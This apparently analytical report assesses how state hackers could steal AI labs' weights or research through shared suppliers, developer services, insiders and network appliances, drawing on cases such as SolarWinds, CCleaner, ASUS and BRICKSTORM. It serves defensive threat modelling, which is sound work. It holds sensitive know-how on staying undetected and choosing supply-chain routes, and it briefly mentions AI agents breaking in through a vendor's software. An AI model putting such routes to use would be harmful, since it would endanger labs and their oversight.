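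Most developer services are far removed from a lab's model weights, but code hosting and automated builds are closer. If a lab builds its training software on a hosted service, an attacker who controls that service could change code that later runs on the same systems as the weights. The service may also store credentials that give access to the lab's cloud account. Both routes require further steps, and a careful lab has reviewers and alarms that could catch the attacker before the weights are reached.

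### Cancelling a token

A stolen token is also easy to revoke. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August 2025, so the attackers could no longer use them. But a lab may need months to replace compromised firmware across a data centre.

However, the attackers had been copying data since 8 August and had apparently finished by the 18th. Cancelling a token prevents further theft but can't recover data already copied. This matters most for research, because the files are small enough to copy quickly. A gigabyte of plain text holds more than 150 million words, probably far more than a lab's most sensitive design documents contain. Copying it takes 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and a little over two hours at 1 megabit per second, which is far too slow for stealing a large model.

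Someone must also know that the token exists. At CrowdSec, the stolen token belonged to a former employee's account.

A better defence is for a service to accept an app's token only from the app's usual network addresses, which makes a stolen token useless elsewhere. The sign-in company Okta, which used Drift, said that this restriction stopped the attackers from using its token. The restriction would not help if the attackers controlled the app's own servers, because their requests would then come from an accepted address.

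Labs can also limit what any one token can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle for protecting research is compartmentalisation, which means that staff see only the projects they work on. An app that one researcher has approved can normally see no more than she can. But a company-wide approval gives an app access across projects, and an attacker inside the chat provider may be able to bypass the divisions between them.

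### Different labs, different tools

Almost every lab needs every kind of service in the table, but the labs don't all buy them from the same companies. Google and Meta built their own systems for storing and reviewing most of their code. Other labs can run a vendor's product on their own servers. This keeps an intruder at the vendor away from their data, but the labs then have to fix the product's flaws themselves. Labs also change tools more easily than clouds or chips, and OpenAI, for example, has dropped Mixpanel.

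No public source lists which frontier labs use which developer services. A reasonable guess is that the most popular code host or chat service holds important internal material for two or three of the five labs. All five publish code on GitHub, but a state can read that public code without breaking in.

### Scores for the class

| Measure | Typical service | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Moderate | High for the largest code hosts and sign-in providers |
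| Privilege | High over research material, low over weights | Higher over weights where a service builds the software that runs beside them |
| Detection risk | Moderate | Lower for an attacker who copies a few documents and leaves |
| Burned capability | Low to moderate | High for lasting access inside a major provider |

The moderate rating for detection risk covers a wide range of cases. JumpCloud noticed its intruders in five days, and Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. But an attacker with a valid token looks like a legitimate app, and one who wants a research note can leave before anyone investigates.

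A state that loses one app's tokens can look for another poorly secured app among the dozens a lab may have connected. Losing a foothold inside a major sign-in or cloud provider would be a much greater loss. The state would probably not risk that foothold for chat messages it could also read through a connected app.

Developer services look like the best of the five classes for stealing research. An attacker who breaches one can get the material directly, whereas a malicious package has to reach the right person's machine first. Developer services rank well below cloud control planes and chip drivers for stealing weights.

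## The case for going around shared suppliers

A state may not need a shared supplier. It could recruit one of the lab's employees, steal someone's password, or break into a poorly monitored machine at the edge of the lab's network. Each of these reaches only one lab, but an attack through a supplier puts a more valuable route at risk. An agency that can get the same access by ordinary means has good reason to save the supplier for a target it can't reach otherwise.

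### People who already have access

An employee with permission to read the model weights doesn't have to get past most of the lab's defences against outsiders. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of model weights, offers a calculation. Suppose a lab gives 50 people full access and is 98 per cent sure that each of them won't leak the weights. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not.

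The result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure. If the lab can be 99.9 per cent sure of each person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 employees well enough to claim even 98 per cent, because the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and someone may bribe, extort or persuade the people who can read them. A lab can also cut the list to ten people, which at 98 per cent each lowers the chance of a leak to about 18 per cent.

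An insider can pass on research even more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some algorithmic insights can be conveyed by a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A recruited researcher could also explain which of a lab's experiments worked, which a thief might struggle to learn from stolen files.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. He took the files without going through a supplier, though the conviction doesn't establish that Chinese intelligence recruited him.

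North Korea has gone further and placed its own people inside companies. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, traces 6 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 to insiders. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers who had got jobs with false or stolen identities, and several stayed for more than a year. They mainly wanted to earn wages for the regime. A state seeking access could use the same method, although a research post at a frontier lab is presumably much harder to get than a remote IT contract.

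### What RAND's experts agreed on

The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk that labs should put significant effort into reducing. Only two of them specialized in insider threats, so the agreement doesn't just reflect specialists favoring their own subject. The experts agreed much less about supply-chain attacks and about what the most capable states can do by any route.

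The experts agreed that insiders matter, but not on how easily a state could recruit one. Their estimates for bribery, extortion and the other ways of using people varied widely, as did their estimates for supply-chain attacks. RAND's findings therefore don't show that the experts expected a state to choose an insider over a supplier. The disagreement about supply-chain attacks doesn't make them unlikely either, since some experts must have rated them well above the average.

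RAND also asked about attacks on an average technology company with basic security. A frontier lab should be harder to break into directly than such a company, but its suppliers may be no better protected than other companies' suppliers.

### Old flaws and guessed passwords

Direct attacks can also take very little effort. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory issued with agencies from six other countries, describes hackers who scan for weak systems automatically and guess passwords for email servers. The eight software flaws it lists have catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023. If a victim discovers such an attack, the state loses almost nothing, because those flaws were already public.

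A frontier lab ought to have fixed flaws that old, but a state can also use newer ones fairly freely. Nevo points to Chinese rules that require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. That gives the state a steady supply of zero-days it didn't have to find itself.

Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, about seven days before the vendor released a fix. In 2018 they began 63 days after the fix. Installing updates promptly therefore protects much less than it used to.

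### BRICKSTORM

Network appliances are special-purpose machines that connect or manage a company's computers, such as firewalls and the gateways staff use to log in from home. Many can't run the security software that monitors laptops and servers, and companies often leave them out of equipment lists and central logs, so an intruder on one has a good chance of going unnoticed.

BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that gives an intruder continuing access to such machines. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, online software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. It attributes them to a group that Google calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. Google doesn't currently treat UNC5221 as the same group as Silk Typhoon, which also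 began targeting IT suppliers, although others have used the names interchangeably.

The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. They mostly moved around with genuine staff passwords, and investigators found no malware sample or control address used on more than one victim. Finding the intruders at one company therefore gave the others little to search for. This is a big advantage over corrupting a supplier, where one alert customer can end the operation everywhere.

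The group took material that would interest anyone who wanted AI research. It read the email of developers, system administrators and people whose work mattered to the Chinese government, and in several cases it downloaded the victim's internal code. At one company it installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation began, set to stay dormant for months.

The group also doesn't seem to have regarded appliance flaws as precious. According to Mandiant, UNC5221 used two zero-days in the same remote-login product within three months in 2025. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an overlapping group had exploited a zero-day in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. That flaw stayed secret for about a year and a half, and losing it probably hurt the group far less than losing a cloud provider's signing key would have.

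BRICKSTORM is much better evidence of how a state stays inside a company than of how it first gets in. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of the original break-in were often gone by the time investigators arrived. The investigators confirmed that the group got in through a zero-day in at least one case, and other traces point to machines at the edge of the network. But an intruder who came in through a supplier a year earlier might have left much the same evidence.

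Frontier labs also differ in how much of this equipment they have. Google moved its staff off conventional remote-login gateways years ago. A young lab that rents nearly everything from a cloud provider may own few appliances, though it will buy more if it builds its own data centres.

### The software providers in the middle

Some of the BRICKSTORM victims supply software or services to other companies. Yoder and colleagues think these victims were valuable partly because they gave the attackers a way to reach their customers, and partly because their data could help the attackers find new zero-days. In one such case, described by Mandiant, intruders it suspects of belonging to UNC5221 broke into an online software provider, then went on to an American legal organisation and an American government-sector body. They were after files on national security and international trade.

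Both sides can cite this. Someone who expects states to go around shared suppliers can point out that the group had to break into the provider first, and did so by ordinary means, without a corrupted chip driver or a cloud provider's signing key. Someone who disagrees can reply that a group this good at direct break-ins still found it worthwhile to reach some victims through a provider, which would have made little sense if breaking into those customers directly had been just as easy.

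They are partly arguing about what counts as "first". The attackers broke directly into their first machine, which belonged to the provider, but from the customer's point of view the attack came through a supplier. A lab deciding where to spend money should probably care more about the customer's view, because it can replace its own weak appliances but not its provider's. So the chain slightly favours those who worry about suppliers, though it supports ranking ordinary software providers highly and is little evidence about clouds or chip vendors.

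Several other state groups have worked this way. Mandiant lists Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that targets telecommunications companies, and a suspected part of APT44, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. A suspected Iranian group, UNC1549, often enters aerospace and defence companies through less protected contractors. In one case it used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that the target had set up for a vendor. A contractor like that may serve only one interesting customer, so attacking it is more like stealing an employee's password than corrupting a product that every lab uses.

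### How intrusions begin

Mandiant's figures for 2025 give a broader picture. The first column covers investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, and the second covers intrusions into victims' cloud environments.

| Way in | All intrusions | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Deceiving someone by phone | 11% | 23% |
| Taking over another intruder's access | 10% | Not listed separately |
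| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Compromised or malicious websites | 8% | Not listed separately |
| Deceptive email | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Another organisation's compromised access | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | 9% |

The first column appears to strongly favour direct routes. Attackers came through another organisation's access in only 5 per cent of cases. Malicious code in a supplier's software falls under "other", but even if it made up that whole category, suppliers would account for only 18 per cent of cases.

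The second column may be the better guide for a frontier lab, because labs work so much in the cloud. In that column, another organisation's access was the second most common way in, so suppliers no longer look like a minor risk. Direct routes still lead when combined, with phone calls, emails, stolen credentials and insiders making up 68 per cent.

These shares include attacks by both spies and criminals. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8 per cent the year before, while 41 per cent wanted money and the aims of another 37 per cent were unclear. A criminal who will take money from any company has little reason to work through a particular supplier to reach a particular victim.

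For espionage, individual campaigns are more informative than the totals. UNC5221 and Salt Typhoon mostly exploited network equipment, and UNC1549 relied heavily on carefully targeted emails. These are direct routes into a target, though all three groups, or clusters that Mandiant suspects belong to them, also used suppliers in some operations.

The figures in the first column also leave out cases where nobody could tell how the attacker got in. These include many of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, so the totals probably underrepresent patient state attackers. It isn't clear which side of the argument the missing cases would support.

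### One lab at a time

The best reply from those who expect a supplier attack is that an attacker has to keep repeating direct attacks. An employee recruited at one lab can't provide access to another, and a stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. Each lab can also make direct entry harder by requiring physical security keys for logins, replacing weak appliances and limiting who can read the weights.

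A supplier may still have access after all that. The lab still installs the supplier's signed updates and accepts its logins, unless someone has restricted those too. Anthropic's account of the Cathedral incident fits this pattern. The start-up's agents reportedly failed against Anthropic's own software before they got in through a vendor's.

Suppose a direct attempt has a 0.2 chance of achieving its aim, a 0.6 chance of staying hidden long enough and a burn of 0.02. Using the formula from the opening section, its net score is 0.10 at one lab and 0.20 across two, which equals the original score of Supplier B, the hypothetical supplier that serves two labs. Across five labs, direct attacks score 0.50, well above Supplier B. If the labs then harden themselves and the chance of achieving the aim falls to 0.05, the direct score drops to 0.01 per lab, or 0.05 across all five. Supplier B still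 scores 0.20, provided the hardening hasn't affected what it can reach.

That condition fails if the lab isolates its weights, so the reply is strongest when the lab has hardened only its own staff and machines.

The formula also leaves out labour, and five direct operations need much more of it than one. AI may be weakening this objection. Arghire (2026) reports in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* that the Chinese state group behind the ConnectWise attacks used an AI hacking tool against hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. This suggests that repeating an attack hundreds of times no longer takes hundreds of skilled people, although the campaign is poor evidence that states prefer direct routes because it involved a shared supplier.

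Supplier attacks may also be getting harder to notice. Mandiant's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes attackers who altered the update servers of the software company AOMEI only for short periods. Customers who updated at other times presumably received normal updates. An attacker who can limit exposure this way has less reason to fear that a supplier's other customers will detect the attack.

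### Evidence that would favour each side

Evidence from a frontier lab would be stronger than any number of cases elsewhere. If investigators traced a state intrusion there to a recruited employee, a stolen password or the lab's own network equipment, that would support the case for direct routes, especially if the same state already had access to one of the lab's suppliers and hadn't used it. A break-in at two labs through the same supplier would support the case for attacking through shared suppliers, as would signs that intruders inside a supplier had searched its customer list for AI companies.

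The timing of attacks would also help test the argument that hardening pushes states towards suppliers. The argument would look weak if states keep attacking through appliances and stolen passwords after labs have hardened both, and much stronger if attacks on labs' vendors rise soon after the labs improve their own defences.

Logs that went back further could resolve some of the uncertainty about BRICKSTORM by letting investigators date the first break-in at each victim and check whether the software providers were breached before their customers. It would also help if Mandiant's data on entry routes were broken down for espionage alone, although the data would still cover only the attacks that someone found. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

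## How many victims state attackers have wanted

People who expect a state to attack through a supplier disagree about whether having many customers makes a supplier a more attractive target. Some think it does, because a single break-in opens thousands of networks. Others think a state wants only a handful of those networks and would rather avoid the rest, since any extra victim might notice the attack.

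In several past operations, investigators counted both the customers who received malicious code and the smaller number the attackers then pursued. These counts allow a partial test of whether a supplier's popularity is what attracts attackers. If it is, attackers whose code reached more customers should generally have pursued more of them.

| Supplier | Date | Attributed to | Received malicious code | Then pursued | Share | Aim |
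|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya) | 2017 | Russia | Users of a Ukrainian tax program | All of them, and many others | – | Destruction |
| CCleaner | 2017 | China, probably | 2.27 million users | 40 computers | 0.0018% | Espionage |
| NetSarang | 2017 | China | Companies in at least 13 countries | One known victim | – | Probably espionage |
| ASUS | 2018 | China, partly confirmed | 500,000 to over 1 million computers | About 600 listed devices | 0.06–0.12% | Unclear |
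| SolarWinds | 2020 | Russia | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100, or more than 200 | 0.6–1.1% | Espionage |
| 3CX | 2023 | North Korea | Users of a business phone app | Fewer than ten known machines | – | Espionage or theft |
| Wallet software | 2025 | North Korea | Users of one wallet service | One | – | Theft |
| Notepad++ | June–December 2025 | China, probably | A few chosen users | The same users | – | Espionage |
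| DAEMON Tools | Early 2026 | No state named | Users in several countries | Government and scientific bodies | – | Probably espionage |

In the three cases with counts of both victims and recipients, the attackers pursued between 40 and about 600 victims. The number of recipients varied far more, from 18,000 to 2.27 million, and the attackers with the most recipients pursued the fewest victims. These cases don't suggest that a state pursues more victims when more are available, but three cases can't establish a rule, and the counts mix computers with whole organisations.

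### Several counts for SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texan company whose Orion software monitors networks. Between March and June 2020 it released versions of Orion that contained a backdoor. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, names Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the attacker.

The most quoted figure, up to 18,000, is the number of customers who downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, SolarWinds complains that the press often mistook this figure for the number of customers hacked. Some customers who downloaded the software never installed it. Others installed it on a server without internet access, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Using a sample of internet address lookups, the company estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated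 with the attackers.

The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). This total is slightly higher than SolarWinds' estimate, probably because it covers the whole spying campaign. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, said in January 2021 that about 30 per cent of the campaign's victims had no direct connection with SolarWinds. If the same proportion applies to the White House's total of about 109, about 76 victims were hacked through SolarWinds, which fits the company's estimate.

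Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020) gives a lower figure, more than 40, but it covers only Microsoft's own customers and dates from the first days of the investigation. Nevo gave the highest figure in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, where he said the attackers installed further malware at more than 200 organisations. That resembles press estimates from the first weeks, before the White House and SolarWinds published theirs.

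Fewer than 100 is probably the best estimate of how many SolarWinds customers the attackers pursued, although the company has an obvious interest in a low number. Even 200 would be only about one customer in 90.

The intruders may also have known who the customers were before they chose among them. SolarWinds found that the intruders had moved a file that may have held data from its customer portal, but it could not determine what was in the file. The portal's databases contained customers' names and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers.

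### CCleaner's 40 computers

In 2017 attackers who wanted to spy on large companies broke into Piriform, the maker of CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up personal computers. They added malicious code to a version that 2.27 million people installed. The code sent the attackers each computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs. According to *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident*, by Avast, the security company that had just bought Piriform, 1,646,536 computers contacted the attackers. The attackers sent a second piece of malware to 40 of them.

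Investigators' first count of the victims was too low. SecurityWeek reported 20 machines at eight organisations, based on logs that covered just over three days. The logs were incomplete because the attackers' database had crashed, probably when their server ran out of disk space. With help from American law enforcement, Avast then found a copy that the attackers had saved on another server. The copy doubled the count and left a gap of only 40 hours in the records.

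The database also showed that the attackers began with a list of target companies but changed it as they saw whose computers had been infected. The two companies with the most infected machines were missing from the list when investigators seized the server, so the attackers had apparently removed them after delivering the second piece of malware. They had also looked for telecoms carriers, hosting companies and domain registrars, which they could have used for further supplier attacks.

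The attackers may have wanted even fewer than 40 victims. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that a more powerful spying tool, ShadowPad, was on four of Piriform's own computers. Avast thinks the attackers meant to install it on customers' machines next, but found no sign that they had. Avast couldn't tell whether they intended to attack all 40, a few or none.

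### ASUS's list of addresses

From June to November 2018, the computer maker ASUS's update service delivered malicious software with ASUS's genuine signature. *Operation ShadowHammer* (Kaspersky, 2019) found it on more than 57,000 Kaspersky users' machines and estimated that it might have affected over a million machines worldwide. *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from CERT-EU, the team that handles security incidents for EU institutions, put the possible total at around 500,000.

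These attackers had a list of targets from the start. Every network adapter has a hardware address, and the malicious update compared the computer's addresses with those stored in the update. If it found a match, it contacted the attackers for further instructions. Otherwise it did almost nothing. Somebody must have collected the addresses beforehand, perhaps during an earlier break-in.

In a later, fuller report, Kaspersky describes more than 200 versions of the malicious code with 14 different lists, which ranged from eight entries to 307. A few addresses were shared by many people because they belonged to common virtual adapters or modems, so for at least some of these the attackers also required a match with the computer's real network card.

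The figure of about 600 therefore counts addresses the attackers were interested in, and nobody has shown that they infected all of those machines. The number of intended victims could be smaller, because some computers account for two addresses, or larger, because Kaspersky may have missed some lists.

The ASUS case is better evidence of how narrowly a capable group can target its victims than of what a state wants. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group whose members also steal for their own profit, often from video game companies. It confirms that the second-stage malware reported in the ASUS case belonged to this group, but it does not confirm that the group corrupted the update. The malware contained references to gaming and was probably meant for the games industry, so at least part of the operation may have been theft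 for personal profit.

### Where attackers make the selection

An attacker can select victims on the customer's computer or before the software gets there. In the ASUS case, every customer received the same kind of malicious update, and the code activated only on selected machines. This method is simple to run, but it leaves evidence on hundreds of thousands of machines, where any security company might find it.

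The Notepad++ attackers avoided this. Notepad++ is a free text editor that many programmers use. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers never changed the editor's source code. They controlled part of the outside hosting that served its updates and sent a few chosen users to a different server, which hosted a malicious installer. Everyone else got the real update. DomainTools attributes the operation with moderate to high confidence to Lotus Blossom, a spying group aligned with China.

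A share like those in the table would be misleading here. Nearly everyone who received the malicious Notepad++ installer was someone the attackers wanted, so the share of recipients pursued could be close to 100 per cent, even though this may be the most selective operation. The method's drawback is that the attackers must keep control of the place where updates come from.

Vanderlee and Carrera saw affected organisations in South Korea and France, while DomainTools describes activity that reached Central America and Oceania. Each source probably saw only some of the victims.

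The attack on DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disc images, was closer to the one on CCleaner. Vanderlee and Carrera report that malicious installers first collected information broadly, in a campaign that targeted Russia, Brazil and Turkey. The attackers started broadly because they didn't yet know whom they would infect. They then sorted through the results for targets of strategic interest and took direct control at government and scientific bodies in Belarus and Thailand.

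The attack on 3CX, which makes phone software for businesses, seems to have worked in a similar way. In 2023 the company distributed a malicious version of its desktop app, and Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the compromise to a North Korean espionage group. Kaspersky reported soon afterwards that it had found a further backdoor on fewer than ten machines and that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. Kaspersky can see only computers that run its products, so the true number may be higher. The attackers had reached 3CX through another supplier, after an employee installed a corrupted trading program.

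The wallet-software case had a single target. North Korean attackers deceived a developer at an organisation that made software for approving cryptocurrency transfers, then altered the software to change one customer's transactions, without needing access to that customer's own systems. Vanderlee and Carrera value the theft at $1.4 billion. The customer was evidently the exchange Bybit, which lost roughly that amount in February 2025.

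Attackers in other supplier-level intrusions showed similar restraint. Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's business service but read mail at only 22 organisations. The attackers inside JumpCloud used their access against fewer than five customers.

### NotPetya wanted everyone

The clear exception is NotPetya, an attack meant to cause damage. In June 2017 Russian attackers spread this malware through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. It then spread by itself from machine to machine and wiped each one. According to the Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, it disrupted the shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck, and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the Trump administration attributed it to Russia's military intelligence services.

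The Slovak security company ESET found that the backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates collected the official registration number of each Ukrainian company that used the program, so the attackers could tell exactly which organisations they had reached. They could have been selective, but they released destructive malware indiscriminately. An attacker who wants to disrupt a country's economy gains from every extra victim, and early discovery matters much less because the damage is already done.

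By choosing M.E.Doc, the attackers were still choosing particular customers. Companies that did business in Ukraine used it to file their taxes, which made it one of the best suppliers to attack for a state that wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy. Most of the foreign damage came from malware that spread beyond those customers, and it's unclear how much of that the attackers intended. NotPetya is therefore an example of a state trying to reach many customers within a target population, which is different from wanting the largest possible number of customers anywhere.

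### What the other customers are good for

A state that wants only a few victims can still prefer a popular supplier. The simplest reason is that it may not know which software its targets use. Suppose it wants to get into at least one of five companies. If each company independently has a 2 per cent chance of using a product, the chance that at least one of the five uses it is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). For a product that 40 per cent of companies use, the chance is about 92 per cent.

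A popular supplier also lets an attacker choose targets after the compromise. Microsoft wrote that the SolarWinds attackers could "pick and choose" among the customers who had installed the update, and the CCleaner attackers revised their target list as companies appeared among the victims. A state's interests change, and an agency with a backdoor in thousands of networks may find a month later that one of them matters. This matters more to an agency with many interests than to one that wants only frontier AI.

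Mandiant adds a less obvious reason, which is that having many victims hides the real target. Investigators who find a set of deceptive emails can often work out from the recipients' addresses what the sender was after. A corrupted update goes to everyone, so the list of recipients reveals very little. In the ASUS case, Kaspersky recovered all of the about 600 network adapter addresses and could tell which companies had made the adapters, but not who owned the computers.

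Having more customers also means more people who might notice the attack. Suppose the malicious code goes to every customer and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing it before the attacker has finished. The chance that nobody notices is about 17 per cent with 18,000 customers and about 98 per cent with 200. Real customers are not equally watchful, and each is less likely to notice code that stays inactive on most machines. But this risk is why attackers work so hard to be selective after breaking into a popular supplier.

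So a popular supplier gives a spy more cover and more victims to choose from, but also more people who could notice the attack. An attacker that already knows its targets use a smaller supplier gives up some of the cover and most of the choice by attacking that supplier, but it may not need either.

### Too few hands?

A state can want more victims than it pursues. Nevo points out that a person controlled each SolarWinds intrusion by hand. An agency with enough staff for 100 intrusions will pursue about 100 victims, even if it would have liked 1,000. On this reading, states are selective because they are short of staff, and AI hacking tools like the one in the ConnectWise attacks might ease that shortage.

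The evidence is mixed on whether labour limits how many victims state attackers pursue. The CCleaner attackers were still looking for more companies when investigators stopped them, which suggests that they had not yet reached everyone they wanted. Their server also needed a lot of manual attention. Avast counted 83 connections by the operators, mostly on weekdays, and concluded that running it was somebody's job. The ASUS attackers, by contrast, built their target lists into the software in advance, so they had decided to ignore nearly everyone before labour became a problem.

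Fear of discovery also gives states a reason to limit their victims, and cheaper labour would not remove that fear. How many victims a state wants makes little practical difference to frontier labs, since any agency has ample capacity to attack five targets. It would matter more to the thousands of ordinary companies around them, which states have so far mostly ignored.

### Some of the chosen few were suppliers

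Attackers may choose a customer because it has customers of its own, as in the BRICKSTORM intrusions. CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers* reports that 44 per cent of the Microsoft customers the attackers targeted were in the IT sector, including software and security companies. Fox reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, warned that the attackers had got into technology companies whose products could be used for more intrusions.

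DomainTools found the same preference in Lotus Blossom, which has repeatedly targeted telecoms operators and IT providers. DomainTools thinks the group chose Notepad++ because its users include programmers and administrators, who have wide access inside their organisations.

This makes it harder to say that a state wants only a supplier's final customers. A company that sells to frontier labs might be among the 100 victims selected from a much larger supplier's customers, and the attackers might then use it to reach the labs. The three published counts include only the victims that investigators could see had been selected, so they may leave out others that the attackers reached through those victims.

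### Breaking Trust and Google's finding

Individual cases could be unusual, so it helps to check them against larger collections. The Atlantic Council's Breaking Trust dataset covers software supply chain attacks and flaws that researchers disclosed before any known use. It grew from 82 attacks in 2020 to 168 in 2023, according to DFRLab's *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023).

*Deep impact* attributes 27 attacks in the dataset's early years to states. China accounts for 11, Russia for five, and North Korea and Iran for one each, with the rest linked to the United States, India, Egypt and Vietnam. *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) counted at least 32 state attacks out of 117, or roughly a quarter. The dataset uses a broad definition that includes, for example, malicious apps in Google's app store and the Equation Group's disk tool, so a state is known to have corrupted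 an established vendor's product in fewer of these attacks.

The Atlantic Council says Chinese attacks tended to be vast, affecting millions of users or hundreds of companies. This is weaker evidence that states like wide reach than it seems, because in two of the Council's main examples, CCleaner and ASUS, the vast numbers count everyone who received the code rather than the victims the attackers wanted. Early response teams have to assume that all recipients are at risk, so published accounts lead with the larger number.

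In the Kingslayer attack, which the Atlantic Council attributes to a group linked to China, a corrupted tool for IT administrators reached universities, military organisations, governments, banks and telecoms companies. The malware could install further software and run commands on all of their systems. The account does not say how many of these organisations the attackers went on to exploit, so they may have wanted many of them, or this may be another attack that reached many organisations to get at a few.

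The Russian attacks suggest that the attackers chose their targets by industry. Three of the five attacks involved targets in the energy sector, which is a small part of any general software supplier's business.

In the most recent check, Vanderlee and Carrera found few cases of vendor tampering from 2025 and early 2026, and those were mostly espionage with deliberately narrow targets. The more widely distributed cases they describe appear to have been motivated by money. In one, attackers compromised software behind car dealers' websites, and in another, software behind online shops.

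Attackers who want money do not always target many victims, however. The thieves who attacked the wallet software chose one victim because it held $1.4 billion. A state that wants frontier model weights is in a similar position, since a few companies hold almost all of them.

### The cases nobody found

All of these operations were discovered, so they probably overrepresent wide deliveries, because an attack that puts malicious code on a million machines is easier to discover than one that puts it on a dozen. If so, states are even more selective than the table suggests. The Atlantic Council describes its dataset as a lower bound and notes that it understates attacks by developing countries, which security companies study less.

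Discovery can also cut an operation short. The CCleaner attackers had only about a month with their infected computers, and with more time they might have picked 400 victims instead of 40. This objection applies less to the SolarWinds count, because those attackers had most of a year after the first malicious release.

Some of these attacks have been attributed more firmly than others. The US government formally blamed Russia for NotPetya and SolarWinds. Mandiant confirms that APT41 carried out the NetSarang attack. Hundreds of companies used the corrupted NetSarang software, and outside reports identified one victim of the second stage, in Hong Kong. Mandiant found some overlap between APT41 and the CCleaner attack, but not enough to attribute it to the group. Avast thought a Chinese group was likely responsible for CCleaner, although the operators' working hours seemed to fit a time zone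 in Russia, Central Asia or India. Vanderlee and Carrera describe the DAEMON Tools attack as likely espionage but don't name a state. If the doubtful cases turned out to be criminal, SolarWinds would be the only operation with both counts and a firm state attribution.

None of the main suppliers in the table clearly belongs to one of the five classes of shared dependency either. They mostly sold or gave away ordinary programs for offices and home computers. The record is evidence of how states treat a supplier's customers, but it provides no direct evidence of whether states would prefer to attack a cloud provider over a driver maker.

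Few of the victims were AI developers, and frontier labs were much smaller targets in 2017 and 2020 than they are now. The closest connections are through the labs' parent companies and partners. ITPro's *Avast* lists Google among the companies that the CCleaner attackers are thought to have wanted, and Nevo names Microsoft as a SolarWinds victim. Neither case is known to have involved AI models.

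### Small suppliers that serve most of the labs

If a state wants to reach only a few customers, a supplier's total number of customers is a poor guide to its appeal. A supplier with 50 customers, four of them frontier labs, offers a route to the same labs as one with 50,000 customers that include those four. The smaller supplier may be the better target, because it has far fewer other customers who could notice the attack and probably a smaller security team.

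Such suppliers exist around every specialised industry. In AI they might include companies that recruit experts to rate models' answers, makers of tools for tracking training runs, and smaller clouds that rent out AI chips. Most of them would not appear on a list of the world's most widely used software. They are also easy to miss in public data, because small private companies seldom publish their full customer lists.

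States have targeted suppliers to reach their customers before. M.E.Doc gave Russia access to businesses in Ukraine. In 2020 a multinational technology company that served Western defence industries had to install tax software to operate in China, and *Deep impact* reports that the software contained sophisticated malware called GoldenSpy. In the wallet-software case, the supplier mattered because of a single customer. These examples are a stronger reason to worry about small suppliers than a general argument about bystanders, although none of them involved an AI company.

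If investigators found malicious code at a company whose main customers were frontier labs, they would know at once what the attacker wanted. An agency that fears retaliation might prefer a supplier with customers so varied that the intended target would be unclear. The labs may also be more watchful than the average customer. If each of five labs has a 5 per cent chance of noticing in time, the chance that none does is about 77 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the 200 ordinary customers in the earlier example.

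A small supplier's customers also can't rely on strangers to find the problem, the way users of a popular package often can. If the product is specialised, the labs may be the only customers able to examine it closely.

Even for a popular product, that outside scrutiny doesn't protect a lab that receives a different version from everyone else, as the Notepad++ victims did. Suppliers can make such substitutions harder by publishing one digital fingerprint for each release somewhere outside their own update servers, so that customers can check that they all received the same file. This check would expose a version made for one lab, but not an update like the one from ASUS, where everybody received malicious code that acted on only a few machines.

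## How soon attacks are found, and what discovery costs the attacker

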